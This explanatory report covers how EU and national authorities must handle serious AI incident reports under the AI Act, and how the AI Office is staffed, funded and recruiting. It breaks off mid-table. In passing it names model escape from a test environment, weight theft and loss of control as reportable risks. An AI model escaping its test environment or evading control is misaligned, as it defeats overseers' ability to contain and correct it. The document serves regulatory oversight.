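# Staff and technical expertise for handling serious AI incident reports at the EU AI Office and national authorities

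## Who receives a serious incident report and what they must do with it

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its heaviest duties fall on companies that make high-risk AI systems or the most capable general-purpose AI models. High-risk systems help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, or serve as safety components in regulated products such as lifts. General-purpose models can perform many different tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. The Act calls the most capable ones, which are mostly large language models, "models with systemic risk".

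The maker of a high-risk AI system must report serious harm it causes to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems already on the market. The maker of a model with systemic risk must report such harm to the AI Office, a directorate of the European Commission. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports on high-risk systems as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns and step in. The reports can serve that purpose only if the authorities have staff who can read a technical account of a failure, judge whether to believe it, and act within days. How many such staff an authority needs, and with what expertise, depends on what the law requires it to do with each report.

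### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the current Act.

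The definition includes harm that an AI system causes "indirectly", so whoever reads the report has to work out how the harm came about. The European Commission's draft guidance proposes a but-for test, under which the AI caused the harm if the harm would not have happened, or would probably not have happened, without the malfunction. A scan-reading system whose error leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis meets that test, even though the doctor made the final decision. The draft also excludes harm from wrong and unexpected use of the system, so the authority has to find out how people used it as well as how it was built.

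One of the four results that make an incident reportable is a breach of fundamental rights duties. The other three include the word "serious" and this one does not, so on a literal reading a single unlawful rejection by a credit-scoring tool would be reportable. The Commission's draft guidance would count only breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, because otherwise authorities would receive a flow of reports that call for no action. This is a sensible filter for offices with few staff, but it is not in the Act itself, and a court could read the article differently.

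### Reports about high-risk systems

Article 73 requires the provider, the company that developed the system and sells it under its own name, to report a serious incident to the authority of each member state where the incident occurred. If one fault harms people in two countries, the provider must file two reports. If the provider does not know exactly where the incident occurred, the draft guidance points to the business address of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

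The provider must report a serious incident immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days after it, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit drops to 10 days for a death and to two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means unlawful conduct that harms the shared interests of people in several member states at once. A provider that does not yet know enough may send an incomplete report and complete it later, so authorities should expect many first reports to contain little information. The law firm OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* notes that the Commission's draft reporting form has five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system.

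Some incidents are not reported this way, or only in part. For medical devices, and for systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III whose providers already report under equivalent EU laws, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights duties. The draft guidance applies this exception broadly, to AI in energy, water, road traffic, digital infrastructure and much of finance, where cybersecurity and resilience laws already require incident reports. On that reading, if a faulty AI system cut the power to a city, the report would go to the cybersecurity or resilience authority. The AI authority would receive one only if the system also breached fundamental rights duties, for example by cutting off poor districts first. Discrimination cases would then make up a large part of the reports AI authorities receive, and assessing them takes expertise in statistics and equality law more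 than in engineering.

### Reports about models with systemic risk

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep track of, document and report, "without undue delay", relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It sets no deadline in days. The Act also does not define a serious incident for a model, since the definition in Article 3(49) covers only AI systems.

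The Code of Practice fills both gaps. The Commission released this voluntary code, which providers can use to show that they comply, on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for models with systemic risk, sets its own deadlines, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved in an incident.

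| Result | High-risk system: report to national authority (Article 73) | Model with systemic risk: report to AI Office (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
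| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, breach of fundamental rights duties, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

The five-day row has no equivalent in Article 3(49). Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A company that signed the Code has promised to report the theft of its model's weights, or a cyberattack in which its model was involved, even if nobody died and no critical infrastructure was disrupted. It is less clear whether a company that did not sign must report these incidents.

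A first report under the Code covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, what the company has done in response, and anything it recommends the AI Office do. The company can send the root cause analysis later, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed. While the incident is unresolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks, and it sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

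The AI Office can receive a series of technical documents over several months about a single unresolved incident, and each needs a reader who can judge whether the company's account of its own model is coherent. Without such a reader, the office would have to rely almost entirely on the company's recommendation.

It is also uncertain how far the duty applies before release. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a model or system goes on the market, while signatories of the Code promise to report throughout a model's life. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was reportable, but that future ones may not be.

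### What the recipient must do

A national authority that receives an Article 73 report has seven days to take appropriate measures under the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which allows authorities to have dangerous products withdrawn or recalled (Article 73(8)). The authority must also notify the Commission of the incident immediately, whether or not it has acted. If the report concerns fundamental rights, it must inform the national bodies that protect them, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities.

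Article 73(6) requires the provider to start its own investigation without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. The provider must also cooperate with the authority, and under the draft guidance, that means answering within 24 hours. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance's examples of such changes are updating the software of the parts involved, overwriting training data and modifying log files. To enforce this rule, an authority needs somebody who knows which files matter and can ask for them in the first days, before a routine update destroys them.

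If the authority has sufficient reason to think that the system presents a risk, Article 79 requires it to evaluate the system against all the Act's requirements. It can demand the documentation and the data sets the company used to train and test the system. It can demand source code only if the code is necessary to assess conformity and tests based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The evaluation has no specific deadline. If the authority finds a breach, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days, or less where sector law is stricter. If the problem extends beyond national borders, the authority tells the Commission and the other member states.

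If the company does not comply, the authority must restrict or ban the system on its national market. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. If any of them does, the Commission decides within six months of the notification whether the measure was justified, and it can reject a badly reasoned ban. Under Article 82, the authority can also issue an order against a system that meets every requirement if the system still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

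When a serious incident report concerns a model, the Act sets the AI Office no deadline for acting on it and does not oblige it to open a case (Article 55). The AI Office may talk to the company, demand documents and information (Article 91) and, after consulting the board of member state representatives, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92). Under Article 93, the Commission can restrict the model or have it withdrawn where that is necessary and appropriate. It can also request mitigation measures, but only where an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The Commission therefore could not request these measures if the AI Office could neither test a frontier model nor find someone to do it.

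### Systems that the AI Office now supervises itself

Until 2026, the AI Office supervised general-purpose models and national authorities supervised most AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, gave the AI Office sole supervision of two classes of system under the new Article 75. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model where the same company, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both, such as a chatbot from the developer of its underlying model. The second is AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act.

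Four exceptions keep some same-company systems under national supervision:

- AI in products that fall under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and toys
- safety components of critical infrastructure
- systems provided by police and border authorities, and by financial institutions where a financial supervisor is already responsible
- systems for the administration of justice

The AI Office's competence also covers only the provider. An employer or hospital that uses the system is supervised by its national authority, unless it belongs to the provider's corporate group.

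Under Article 75(1a), providers of high-risk systems in the AI Office's remit report incidents to the AI Office. Most of Article 73 applies to these reports, including the seven-day deadline for responding. The Office has no fixed deadline for responding to reports about the models such systems are built on. It must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is situated, which may not be a country where anyone was harmed.

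For these systems, the Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority and some additional ones. It can inspect premises, order a company to keep data, accept binding commitments, impose fines, and recover the cost of its work from companies that broke the rules. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The detailed rules for such proceedings were still a draft when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, published its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Recital 29 asks the Commission to give the Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise for this work.

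### When the duties begin

The duty to report incidents with models has applied since 2 August 2025, along with the other rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's powers to demand information, test models and order recalls took effect on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The AI Office's powers over systems took effect the same day.

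The European Parliament and Council postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, citing delays in both technical standards and the national authorities. This may not delay incident reports, because the postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which was not postponed, so the general starting date of 2 August 2026 applies to it. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* page, on a website that reproduces the law, still gave that date in September 2026.

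But Article 73 binds "providers of high-risk AI systems", and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1 of the postponed chapter. Until Article 6 applies, it is hard to identify any system whose provider must report. The duty of deployers to tell providers about incidents is in Section 3, which is also postponed, and the Commission has until September 2027 to publish its guidance on how providers should monitor systems after sale. The better reading is that Article 73 is formally in force but covers almost no systems, and that national authorities will receive their first compulsory reports from 2 December 2027. A cautious company might report earlier, and authorities are free to read such reports.

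Two further provisions will reduce the number of early reports. Recital 39 lets a company keep selling a type of high-risk system without additional obligations if it sold the first unit before the cut-off date and leaves the design unchanged. That wording seems broad enough to cover incident reporting, so a company selling an old, unchanged hiring tool might never have to file a report. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's ordinary regime, and the Commission must add matching duties, including incident reporting, to the separate machinery regulation by August 2028.

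The guidance that should settle such points is unfinished, although the Act required it by 2 August 2025. The European Commission announced a draft on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). A final version was to follow and to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Commission's page still offered only the draft in May 2026, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. The draft's entry on the Commission's own duties is a single line in note form about an alert system, and a sentence on when companies should contact the bodies that certify products breaks off after "if:". The draft also still lists machinery among the products that Article 73 covers.

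### One invented report, from arrival to order

Suppose that in March 2028 a retail chain screens job applications in Portugal and Slovakia with software from an Austrian company. The company built the software on a language model licensed from an American developer and launched it in January 2028, so the grace period for older systems does not apply. A personnel manager in Lisbon notices that the software rejects nearly everyone with a career gap of more than a year. Most of these applicants are women who had children. The chain tells the Austrian company within 24 hours, the limit in the draft guidance, and the company finds the same pattern in Bratislava.

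Recruitment software is on the Annex III list, and a tool that shuts out applicants by gender is one of the draft's examples of a reportable breach. The company must report to both countries, but the deadline is unclear. The two-day limit applies if the fault harmed the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where the act "originated or took place", or where the provider is established. If the act took place in Austria, where the developers made the error, Portugal and Slovakia count as two other states. If it took place where the software read the CVs, they don't count and the limit is 15 days. It is also debatable whether job applicants have a collective interest in the required sense, since the draft's examples are the environment, public health and democratic institutions. The company's lawyers would probably advise filing an incomplete report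 on the second day.

An official in Lisbon first checks whether the system is high-risk, whether the report belongs with Lisbon or the AI Office, and whether the harm is widespread enough to qualify as a serious incident. The same official notifies the Commission and the equality body. This work requires a good grasp of procedure and a colleague who can answer questions about the technology. Another official in Bratislava does the same work on the same report, because the Act appoints no lead authority. If the system presents a serious risk in both countries, the two authorities can propose a joint investigation coordinated by the AI Office.

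The authority has seven days to take a measure, and to choose one it needs at least a provisional idea of the cause. Finding the cause requires someone who understands machine learning. They would secure the logs and the version history, then feed the software pairs of CVs that differ only in the career gap and compare the scores. The fault may lie in the company's own training data, in a setting that the retail chain chose, or in the underlying American model, and each would lead to a different order against a different party. If the investigation leads to the model and the authority cannot get the information itself despite every appropriate effort, it may ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. That reply may arrive well after the seven days, so the first measure will usually have to be a stopgap, such as a suspension of automatic rejections.

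The test results still do not show whether the rejections were unjustified. A recruiter would know whether recent experience matters for a shop assistant as it might for a pilot, and whether anybody ever looked at the rejected CVs. The equality body can supply part of this knowledge. If the documents do not settle the matter, it can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system, which the authority must do within a reasonable time.

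The last step is to write the order. A lawyer has to connect a statistical pattern to a rule of equality law and to a specific requirement of the AI Act, respect the company's procedural rights, and give it no more than 15 working days to correct the problem. If the company refuses and Portugal bans the software, the reasoning has to convince the other 26 member states and the Commission.

If the American developer had built the hiring software itself, the report would have gone to the AI Office, which would have had the seven days to act. In that time, the Office would have needed someone in Brussels who knows how Portuguese and Slovak shops hire. It would have passed the information to the country where the developer has its legal representative, perhaps Ireland, while the authorities in Lisbon and Bratislava would still have been responsible for the retail chain's own conduct.

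## How many people the AI Office has and what they work on

The AI Office had 145 staff in late July 2026, days before its enforcement powers took effect, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The AI safety unit had 38 staff and the regulation and compliance unit had 34. The other 73, about half the total, worked in the rest of the Office, which deals largely with research, innovation and policy rather than enforcing the AI Act.

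### Two years to reach the planned size

In May 2024, the Commission announced that the AI Office would employ more than 140 people when it began work on 16 June, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024).

Hiring took much longer than that. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page listed "more than 125" staff in 2025 and still gave that number in May 2026, when it was probably out of date. Some time before August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reported this for the news agency Agence Europe in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

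So the Office took about two years to reach the size the Commission had announced for its first day. In the meantime, the Code of Practice and the Digital Omnibus, which both came after the 2024 plan, gave it more to do.

### What the units do

The regulation and compliance unit contributes to investigations and sanctions. The AI safety unit looks for systemic risks in models and ways to reduce them. An incident report about a model needs both units, because the safety unit has to judge whether the company's technical account of the failure is plausible, and the regulation and compliance unit has to turn that judgement into a request for documents, an order or a fine that would hold up in court.

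The Office has four other units: Excellence in AI and Robotics, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, AI for Societal Good, and AI in Health and Life Science. If the remaining 73 people were spread evenly, each unit would have about 18. Two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs, work outside the units, and the count of 145 may or may not include them.

Much of the work in this half of the Office is promoting AI. The European Commission gives the Office a role in the AI Continent action plan of April 2025, which is meant to make better use of Europe's researchers and industries, and in the Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, which encourages companies, especially small ones, to use AI. GenAI4EU supports new applications of generative AI in 14 industrial sectors and the public sector. The Commission set up the Office to encourage AI as well as to police it, and only about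 half of its 145 staff are regulators.

Not all of the 72 people in the two enforcement units are available to work on incidents, because the Office also develops methods for testing models, helps national authorities apply the Act consistently, and drafts codes of practice, guidelines and detailed rules. In November 2025 the Commission was preparing twelve sets of guidance on the AI Act, on subjects from the classification of high-risk systems to the overlap with data protection law. One was the guidance on serious incidents, which is apparently still unfinished. The negotiations over the Omnibus may have delayed it, but the delay also fits the Commission's description of its AI staff as fully occupied.

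### Why the figures for enforcement staff differ

Most articles about enforcement give a much smaller number than 145, between 35 and a little over 40. For example, the headline of The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gives the number as 36. The figures differ partly because people count different things.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Commission official, in Soares | Regulation and compliance unit |
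| About 35 | Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, in Soares | People who "work on enforcement" |
| 36 | The Next Web | Unit that evaluates the most advanced models |
| 38 | Commission official, in Soares | AI safety unit |
| Over 40 | Virkkunen, in Pisonero Hernández | AI safety unit |

The figures of 36, 38 and "over 40" almost certainly all describe the AI safety unit. The highest figure is the oldest, so if all three are right, the unit lost a few people shortly before its powers began. It is at least as likely that Virkkunen's staff counted people whom others left out, such as trainees, national experts on loan or recruits who had not yet arrived. The Commission does not appear to have explained the difference, which is only four or five people and matters little.

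It is less clear whom Touzet's figure of about 35 includes. It could be a rounded count of either unit but is too low to cover both, so it leaves out either most of the technical staff or most of the lawyers. She used it to argue that the Office should concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models, advice that would also make sense with 72 people.

About 38 people work in the AI Office unit that can assess a company's technical account of what its model did, and about 72 work in the units that could take part in a case from the first report to a fine. No published figure counts only the people who handle incident reports. There may be only a handful of them, since the Office is unlikely to keep a large team waiting for reports that may arrive rarely.

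### How many of them have technical training

Virkkunen's reply to Parliament is the main official evidence on the staff's skills. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the conservative ECR group, had asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. His question followed revelations about Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen answered that most of the 40-odd people in the safety unit had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity".

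A majority of a little over 40 people is at least 21 and could be nearly all of them. The emphasis on cybersecurity suits some of the most serious incidents that companies must report under the Code of Practice, such as the theft of a model's weights or a cyberattack that a model helped carry out. Security specialists know how to read logs, reconstruct an intrusion and spot gaps in a company's timeline.

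But cybersecurity is only one of the four systemic risks that the Commission has named. According to The Next Web, the others are AI-assisted biological attacks, loss of control over a model, and large-scale manipulation. Security training helps with loss of control if a model breaks out of its test environment, but it helps much less with deciding whether a chatbot's answers gave real assistance to someone trying to grow a pathogen. Virkkunen's answer also covered only the safety unit. Once the postponed high-risk rules apply, the Office will also receive reports about certain high-risk systems, and assessing a report about hiring or credit software requires statisticians and equality lawyers.

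Virkkunen pointed to help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, and from that department's separate cybersecurity unit. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos, but The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos. The Office could only make voluntary requests until August 2026. Virkkunen told Müller that from then on companies would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models.

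### What the Commission asked for in the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission sent the European Parliament and Council its proposal for the Digital Omnibus, with a financial statement estimating the staff and money the new law would require. The statement contains the most detailed public account of what the Commission thought the Office would need for its new work on AI systems.

The Commission listed "dealing with serious incidents" among the new tasks. The others include examining documentation, data sets and, where necessary, source code; supervising tests in real conditions; handling complaints; checking systems that their makers say are not high-risk; imposing penalties; and assessing some systems before they go on sale. From 2028, the Office would also have to run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can test new systems. The Commission estimated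 that all these tasks together would require 53 full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person working full-time for a year. It did not say how many of the 53 would work on incidents.

| | Moved from other work | New | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| External staff | 10 | 38 | 48 |
| Total | 15 | 38 | 53 |

The Commission uses "external staff" to mean people who work for it but are neither permanent officials nor temporary staff. The 48 would include 43 contract agents, who are Commission employees on fixed-term contracts, and five seconded national experts, whom member states lend to the Commission.

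The 15 people moved from other work would bring little new technical skill. Five are officials, whose profiles the Commission did not describe. Five are contract agents with legal and procedural expertise, three would set up and run the sandbox, and two have IT and administrative profiles and would manage the software. The engineers and data scientists the Office needs to examine a failed system would therefore have to come mostly from the 38 new posts. The Commission wrote that its AI Office staff were already "fully allocated" to putting the Act into effect, so moving the 15 would leave other work undone.

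The 48 external staff would cost €4.858 million in 2027, or about €101,000 each. The five officials would cost €940,000, or €188,000 each. These are average costs to the budget and are a poor guide to what any one person earns. The 38 new posts would cost about €3.8 million a year at the average for external staff.

For 2027, the Commission added about €1.4 million for other administrative costs and €500,000 for operations. These and some small items bring the year's total to €7.7 million. The Commission planned no separate spending on IT. Staff would instead try to extend the tools the Office was already building to handle cases and exchange information with national authorities. Most of those tools were still in development or not yet launched.

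None of this would increase the EU's total spending. The Commission intended to take the money from the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital technology, and for 2027 from the part of the programme that supports AI. Hiring an extra contract agent to supervise AI companies would therefore leave slightly less money for developing and deploying AI.

The Commission budgeted for the 48 external staff for six months of 2026, at half the yearly cost, and wrote that the additional resources should be in place before the rules on AI systems began to apply. Under that plan, the new staff would have been at work around 2 August 2026, when the Office's new powers took effect.

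### Thirty-eight posts that depended on the 2027 budget

Some press reports in the summer of 2026 gave the impression that this had happened. On 31 July, McNeil (2026) wrote in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the EU was "now expanding" the Office with 38 additional people who would begin monitoring AI companies. A day earlier, Soares had reported that the 38 posts were a proposal and still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The same figure appears in the financial statement from the previous November. The existing safety unit also happens to have 38 people, so it is easy to confuse current staff with the posts the Commission hoped to fill.

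An earlier MLex report, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, overstated the number in a different way. It described a plan to hire an additional 53 people, which includes the 15 who would only change jobs. The mistake is easy to make because a footnote in the Commission's financial statement calls all 48 external staff "additional", although 10 of them would come from the current workforce. The Office opened a call for contract agents in July 2026, but a call for applications does not itself fund any posts.

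The budget has since passed. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, decide on it each year. The governments set out their position on 4 September in the Council of the European Union's *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027* (2026). They wanted to cut about €1 billion from the Commission's draft, including €55 million from the Digital Europe Programme, about 14 times the yearly cost of the 38 posts. They also wanted to freeze support spending, which covers the cost of running a programme, at its 2026 level. That freeze was aimed at costs other than salaries, so it threatened the €1.4 million for administration more than the pay of contract agents.

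The Parliament's budget committee voted in October to reverse all of the Council's cuts, according to *The European Union's budget for 2027* (2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, EPRS. Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 11 November, according to EPRS's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026), and the Parliament gave its final approval later that month by 406 votes to 184. The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026) reported that the Parliament had secured €300 million more than the Commission first proposed. The newspaper listed research, transport, energy networks and border management among the areas receiving the extra money, but did not list AI supervision.

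It is still unclear whether the 38 posts survived, but indirect evidence suggests they could have. The Council of the European Union's *Joint text on the general budget of the European Union* (2026) restores the Commission's original amounts for managing several research programmes. These include €89.7 million for managing Horizon Europe, which the Council had wanted to cut to €77.4 million. If the Digital Europe Programme was treated the same way, the money for the posts should be available.

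Having the money available does not guarantee that the posts will be filled. The budget fixes an amount for each line, and the Commission decides how many contract agents to hire with it and where they will work. The Commission sets out its planned external staff in a working document that accompanies each draft budget, but by early December 2026 it does not appear to have announced that the AI Office would get its 38 posts. The sum is tiny in a budget of €199.7 billion, so if the posts are not created, the Commission most likely preferred to spend the money on something else.

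### Whether central supervision saves staff

In its financial statement, the Commission argues for having the AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervise these AI systems, largely because specialists are scarce. Member states struggle to recruit them, so a central team would take over some of the most complex systems. The Office also evaluates the models on which many of these systems run, so it would already know something about a system when it failed. Companies would deal with one regulator and one interpretation of the law.

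Pooling 53 people in a single team allows for several specialists in each of machine learning, cybersecurity, equality law and legal procedure. Spread across 27 member states, they would come to about two per country, too few to cover all four fields. Pooling also avoids duplicate work. If a model developer's own hiring software rejected mothers in ten countries, then without pooling, ten authorities would have to investigate the same fault, each with seven days to act.

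The benefit is greatest when the fault lies in the model itself, because the Office may already hold the developer's documentation and test results. It is smaller when the problem comes from how an employer or a bank used the software. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that national authorities still supervise most of those users, as well as the systems that fall under the law's exceptions. A country that hands some cases to the Office therefore still needs staff who understand AI.

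Five members of the European Parliament from several political groups wrote to the Commission on 18 May 2026 that the Office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks", The Next Web reported. The Commission had acknowledged in its own statement that it expected a "significant increase" in the number of systems under the Office's supervision and that current staff were sufficient only for the existing ones.

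The Commission did not estimate how many systems there would be. It made that number a performance indicator, to be counted once the work was under way. Without an estimate, nobody outside the Commission can check whether 53 is enough. The Commission cited its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as proof that central supervision works, and it has acted against several platforms under that law. But it did not say how many people those cases took or how long they lasted, and both figures are needed to judge the AI Office's staffing.

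Even a large number of systems may produce few incident reports, because only the makers of high-risk systems have to file them, and most chatbots and platform features are not high-risk. Staff are more likely to be short of time for incident reports because of their other duties. The same few people may have to handle a complaint about an unlabelled chatbot, a dispute over whether a system is high-risk and a report of discriminatory hiring software. The incident report has a seven-day deadline and model evaluations have none, so a short-staffed office would be tempted to postpone the evaluations, and would then know less about the models when the next serious report arrived.

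If all 38 posts went to the two enforcement units, their staff would rise by about half, from 72 to 110. The 15 transfers could raise that to 125, but only if they came from the units that promote AI, because moving a lawyer from one task to another within regulation and compliance adds no staff. The Commission expected to find people with legal and procedural expertise for the new enforcement work. Many of the Office's staff with that background presumably already work in enforcement, so the gain would probably be closer to 38 than to 53.

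The objection that cases would grow faster than staff has so far proved correct in one respect. The Office has had exclusive power over these systems since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, but the posts meant to support it had to wait for the 2027 budget. The Office has therefore gone more than four months without the additional staff the Commission considered necessary for its wider remit. Some of the new work has already begun, because most of the transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content also took effect on 2 August.

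The delay has done less harm to the handling of incident reports because the high-risk rules were postponed. The Office is unlikely to receive compulsory reports about high-risk systems before 2 December 2027. If the Commission fills the posts in the first half of that year, the new staff would have at least five months to learn the work before those reports begin. But companies have had to send reports about models since August 2025, and staff already in the safety unit read them.

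## How the AI Office hires, and what it pays

In July 2026, shortly before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office invited applications for about 40 enforcement jobs. These are almost certainly the 38 posts in the Commission's plan for the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), recruits would start during 2027 as contract agents, mostly in the regulation and compliance unit or the AI safety unit. Both units work on incident reports about models, so this round of hiring will largely determine who reads such reports over the next few years.

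The Commission made all of these jobs conditional on the 2027 budget, which has since passed, and on the EU's next long-term budget, which covers 2028 to 2034. It also reserved the right to change, postpone or stop the recruitment. A one-year contract that starts in mid-2027 ends in mid-2028, so staying longer depends on the long-term budget, which the EU had not agreed when candidates applied.

### Who can apply, and for what work

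Applicants must be citizens of an EU member state, which excludes nearly all the British and American specialists who have tested advanced models for their own governments. Applicants also need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. English is an official EU language, so this rule excludes few European researchers.

The Commission sought four kinds of staff. Three are in function group IV (FG IV), the highest group of contract agents, which requires a university education. The fourth kind, paralegals, is in FG III.

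| Profile | What the Commission asks for | Work that bears on incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Technology specialist (FG IV) | Skills in one or more of ten technical fields | Testing models and systems; investigating possible infringements, sometimes jointly with member states |
| Legal officer (FG IV) | Law degree and two or three years' relevant experience | Investigating possible infringements in teams with technical staff |
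| Operations specialist (FG IV) | Experience in coordination, project management or office processes | Sorting incoming communications, following up with companies, flagging inconsistencies and missed deadlines |
| Paralegal (FG III) | Post-secondary diploma and two years' relevant experience | Keeping case files, tracking deadlines, gathering evidence and reviewing it for the first time |

None of the job descriptions mentions serious incident reports. An operations specialist would probably be the first to open a report, and would notice if a company missed one of the updates that the Code of Practice requires every four weeks. A technology specialist would then judge whether the company's explanation made sense.

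The ten technical fields include the security of model weights, AI-enabled cyberattacks, model testing and loss of control, which match the incidents that companies must report under the Code. The list also includes social scientists who can design experiments and surveys, which would help with cases such as hiring software that rejects too many women. It does not include incident investigation (reconstructing from logs what went wrong) as a separate field, though many security specialists and auditors will have done some.

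The Commission has changed what it looks for in lawyers. In an earlier round that closed in January 2025, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2024) required a master's degree in law and at least three years' work on EU digital legislation. In 2026 the Commission accepted two years' experience with a master's degree or three with a bachelor's, and also counted work in competition and product safety law. But it also wanted people who had taken part in compliance checks, audits or investigations, either for an authority or for the companies under scrutiny. This fits the office's move from writing guidance to building cases.

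### From registration to contract

A Polish security engineer with eight years' experience who lives in Warsaw and wants to become a technology specialist would apply in two steps. She would first register as a candidate for FG IV contract work in the database of EPSO, the EU's recruitment office. She would then fill in a separate form for the AI Office by midday on 8 September 2026. The Office keeps the form and searches those it holds each time a job becomes vacant.

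If she is among the best matches, the Office may invite her to an interview, to EPSO's computer-based multiple-choice test, or to both. She can apply before passing the test, but she must pass it before the Commission can hire her. Even then, the Commission doesn't have to offer her a job. It also applies rules on conflicts of interest, which could matter if she has worked for an AI company or owns shares in one.

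The Commission's description of the process mentions no coding exercise or other technical test, although interviewers may well ask technical questions. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI models, tells technical applicants on its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, to expect one or two skills assessments, such as a take-home coding test, and two to four interviews. That is at least as many stages as the AI Office uses. But the institute advertises specific jobs, whereas the AI Office collects applicants in a pool and contacts some of them later.

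The engineer could wait almost four months after the deadline if the Office hires her at the start of 2027, and almost sixteen if it hires her at the end of that year. The Commission had planned a faster process for the lawyers who applied by January 2025, with interviews early that year and the first starting dates in spring.

Her first contract would last one year, and the Commission could extend it to a total of six years. If she started in March 2027 and got no extension, she would leave in March 2028, just as her training became useful and about three months after makers of hiring and credit software must start filing incident reports. Even with every possible extension, she would have to leave in 2033, and the Office would lose her knowledge of each company's models and past failures.

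The Office also hires on other terms. The European Commission (2024) sought a national expert for the regulation and compliance unit, on loan from a member state for an initial year, and the European Commission (2025) advertised a temporary agent post in the same unit. Temporary agents also have fixed-term contracts, but the Commission pays them on the same scale as permanent officials.

### What a contract agent earns

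A contract agent's starting salary depends on function group and years of experience. *2025 Annual Update of the Remuneration and Pensions* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) sets the amounts, and *Remuneration* (European Defence Agency, 2025) shows how experience determines the starting grade. The careers website euemployment.eu (2026) gives the same experience bands for function group IV.

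| Function group | Experience | Starting grade | Basic pay per month | Basic pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FG III | Under 5 years | 8 | €3,476 | €41,700 |
| FG III | 5 to 15 years | 9 | €3,932 | €47,200 |
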